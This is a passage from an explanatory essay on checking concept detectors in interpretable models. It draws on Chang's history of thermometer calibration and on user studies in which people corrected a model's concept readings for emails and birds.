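Such models can be slightly less accurate than ordinary concept bottleneck models. On celebrity faces, their balanced concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary model, although on birds the two were equal. More prototypes improve accuracy but give people more to inspect. An opaque network still decides which prototype an image resembles, so a person can confirm that a prototype is red without knowing why the network matched it to a particular photograph. Prototypes also don't help with a concept that nobody can recognise by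 eye.

### How thermometers improved without a true temperature

Thermometers improved even when people had no true temperatures to check them against. NYU's course notes *Inventing Temperature* follow the philosopher Hasok Chang's account in his book of the same name.

A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid, so its maker needs to know how volume depends on temperature. But finding that out by experiment already requires a way to measure temperature. As a result, early thermometers gave different readings at the same temperature. If makers marked 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them evenly, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50.

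In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50 degrees, and mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, then all thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 354 if it was made with one kind of glass and 360.5 if it was made with another. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees,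 so Regnault could choose air without knowing any true temperature.

Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, people start from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. Regnault's air thermometer even contained a mercury thermometer, whose errors were acceptable because they had little effect on the result.

Developers can do something similar with detectors. They can train several, using different starting points, hospitals and groups of annotators, and run them on the same unlabelled inputs. If the readings differ widely, the detectors can't all be measuring the same concept accurately. The developers can then check the cases where the detectors disagree for bad labels or a vague definition, correct what they find and train again.

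Passing this test is weaker evidence for a detector than for a thermometer. Regnault varied the glass because glass could disturb the reading. A developer of detectors often doesn't know what to vary, and the detectors may rely on the same shortcut. Also, if annotators see the readings and adjust their labels to match, agreement will rise even if the detector hasn't improved. To guard against this, developers can keep a set of clear cases labelled by people who haven't seen any readings.

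Regnault's test also assumes that a thing can have only one temperature at a time. An email may not have one correct level of urgency, so two detectors that disagree about it could each be a good model of a different reader. And if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with the other types, the test could not have shown which type was right.

According to further notes from NYU, Chang presents this way of working as an account of how knowledge progresses rather than how it is justified. Repeatedly correcting a detector can therefore give developers reason to think the new version is better than the old one, but a hospital also needs to know whether the new version is good enough to use.

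### What happens when people check the readings

If testers can't establish how reliable a detector is, its users could check each reading themselves. Bogani and colleagues tested how well this works in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items. Participants who had the model's help saw eight items it had classified correctly and two it had got wrong.

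Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, and some also saw its six concept readings. A final group could change the readings by clicking on them and see whether the model's answer changed. The table describes this last group.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right readings that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed a reading | 82% | 88% |
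| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |
| Participants who never changed a reading | 36% | 35% |

Participants were better at spotting wrong readings on the birds, where the concepts are visible, than on the emails. Changing a reading was associated with better final answers on the birds but not on the emails. Even on the birds, participants left two thirds of the wrong readings unchanged, although the researchers had chosen photographs that showed every trait clearly.

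These rates mean that checking can do more harm than good. Suppose a detector gets 100 of 1,000 readings wrong. At the rates for birds, users would fix 33 of those but spoil 45 of the 900 correct ones, leaving 112 errors. At the rates for emails, they would leave 159. Users would reduce errors only if the detector were wrong more than about 13% of the time on birds, or 29% on emails. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the instructions invited people to experiment with the readings, and not every change was meant as a correction. Language models also supplied the email labels, so some of the email readings counted as right may have been wrong.

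*Measuring What Matters* found in one setting that correcting more readings can help less. The model's accuracy was 84.5% without corrections. It rose to 88.6% when an expert corrected at most one doubtful reading per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert corrected all of them. Perfect corrections of every doubtful reading raised accuracy to 92.0%, while a language model's corrections lowered it to 83.6%.

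The participants also made the final decision themselves, so the readings could help even if nobody changed them. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw the readings but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. Across all emails, however, people working alone got 76% right, the answer-only group 81%, and the groups with readings 83%. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

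On the birds, people working alone got 73% right, those who saw only the answer 79%, and those who could change the readings 83%. The last two figures were not significantly different either. People who changed at least one reading got 86% right, and the difference between them and those who saw only the answer was just significant. They may have been more motivated than the others, though Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out people who changed nothing didn't improve accuracy similarly on the emails.

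A radiologist might check more carefully than the participants, who were members of the public with little at stake. But expertise wouldn't help much with a reading such as "will spread within five years". A doctor who changes that reading is making another prediction, and it will take years to learn whether the doctor or the detector was right.
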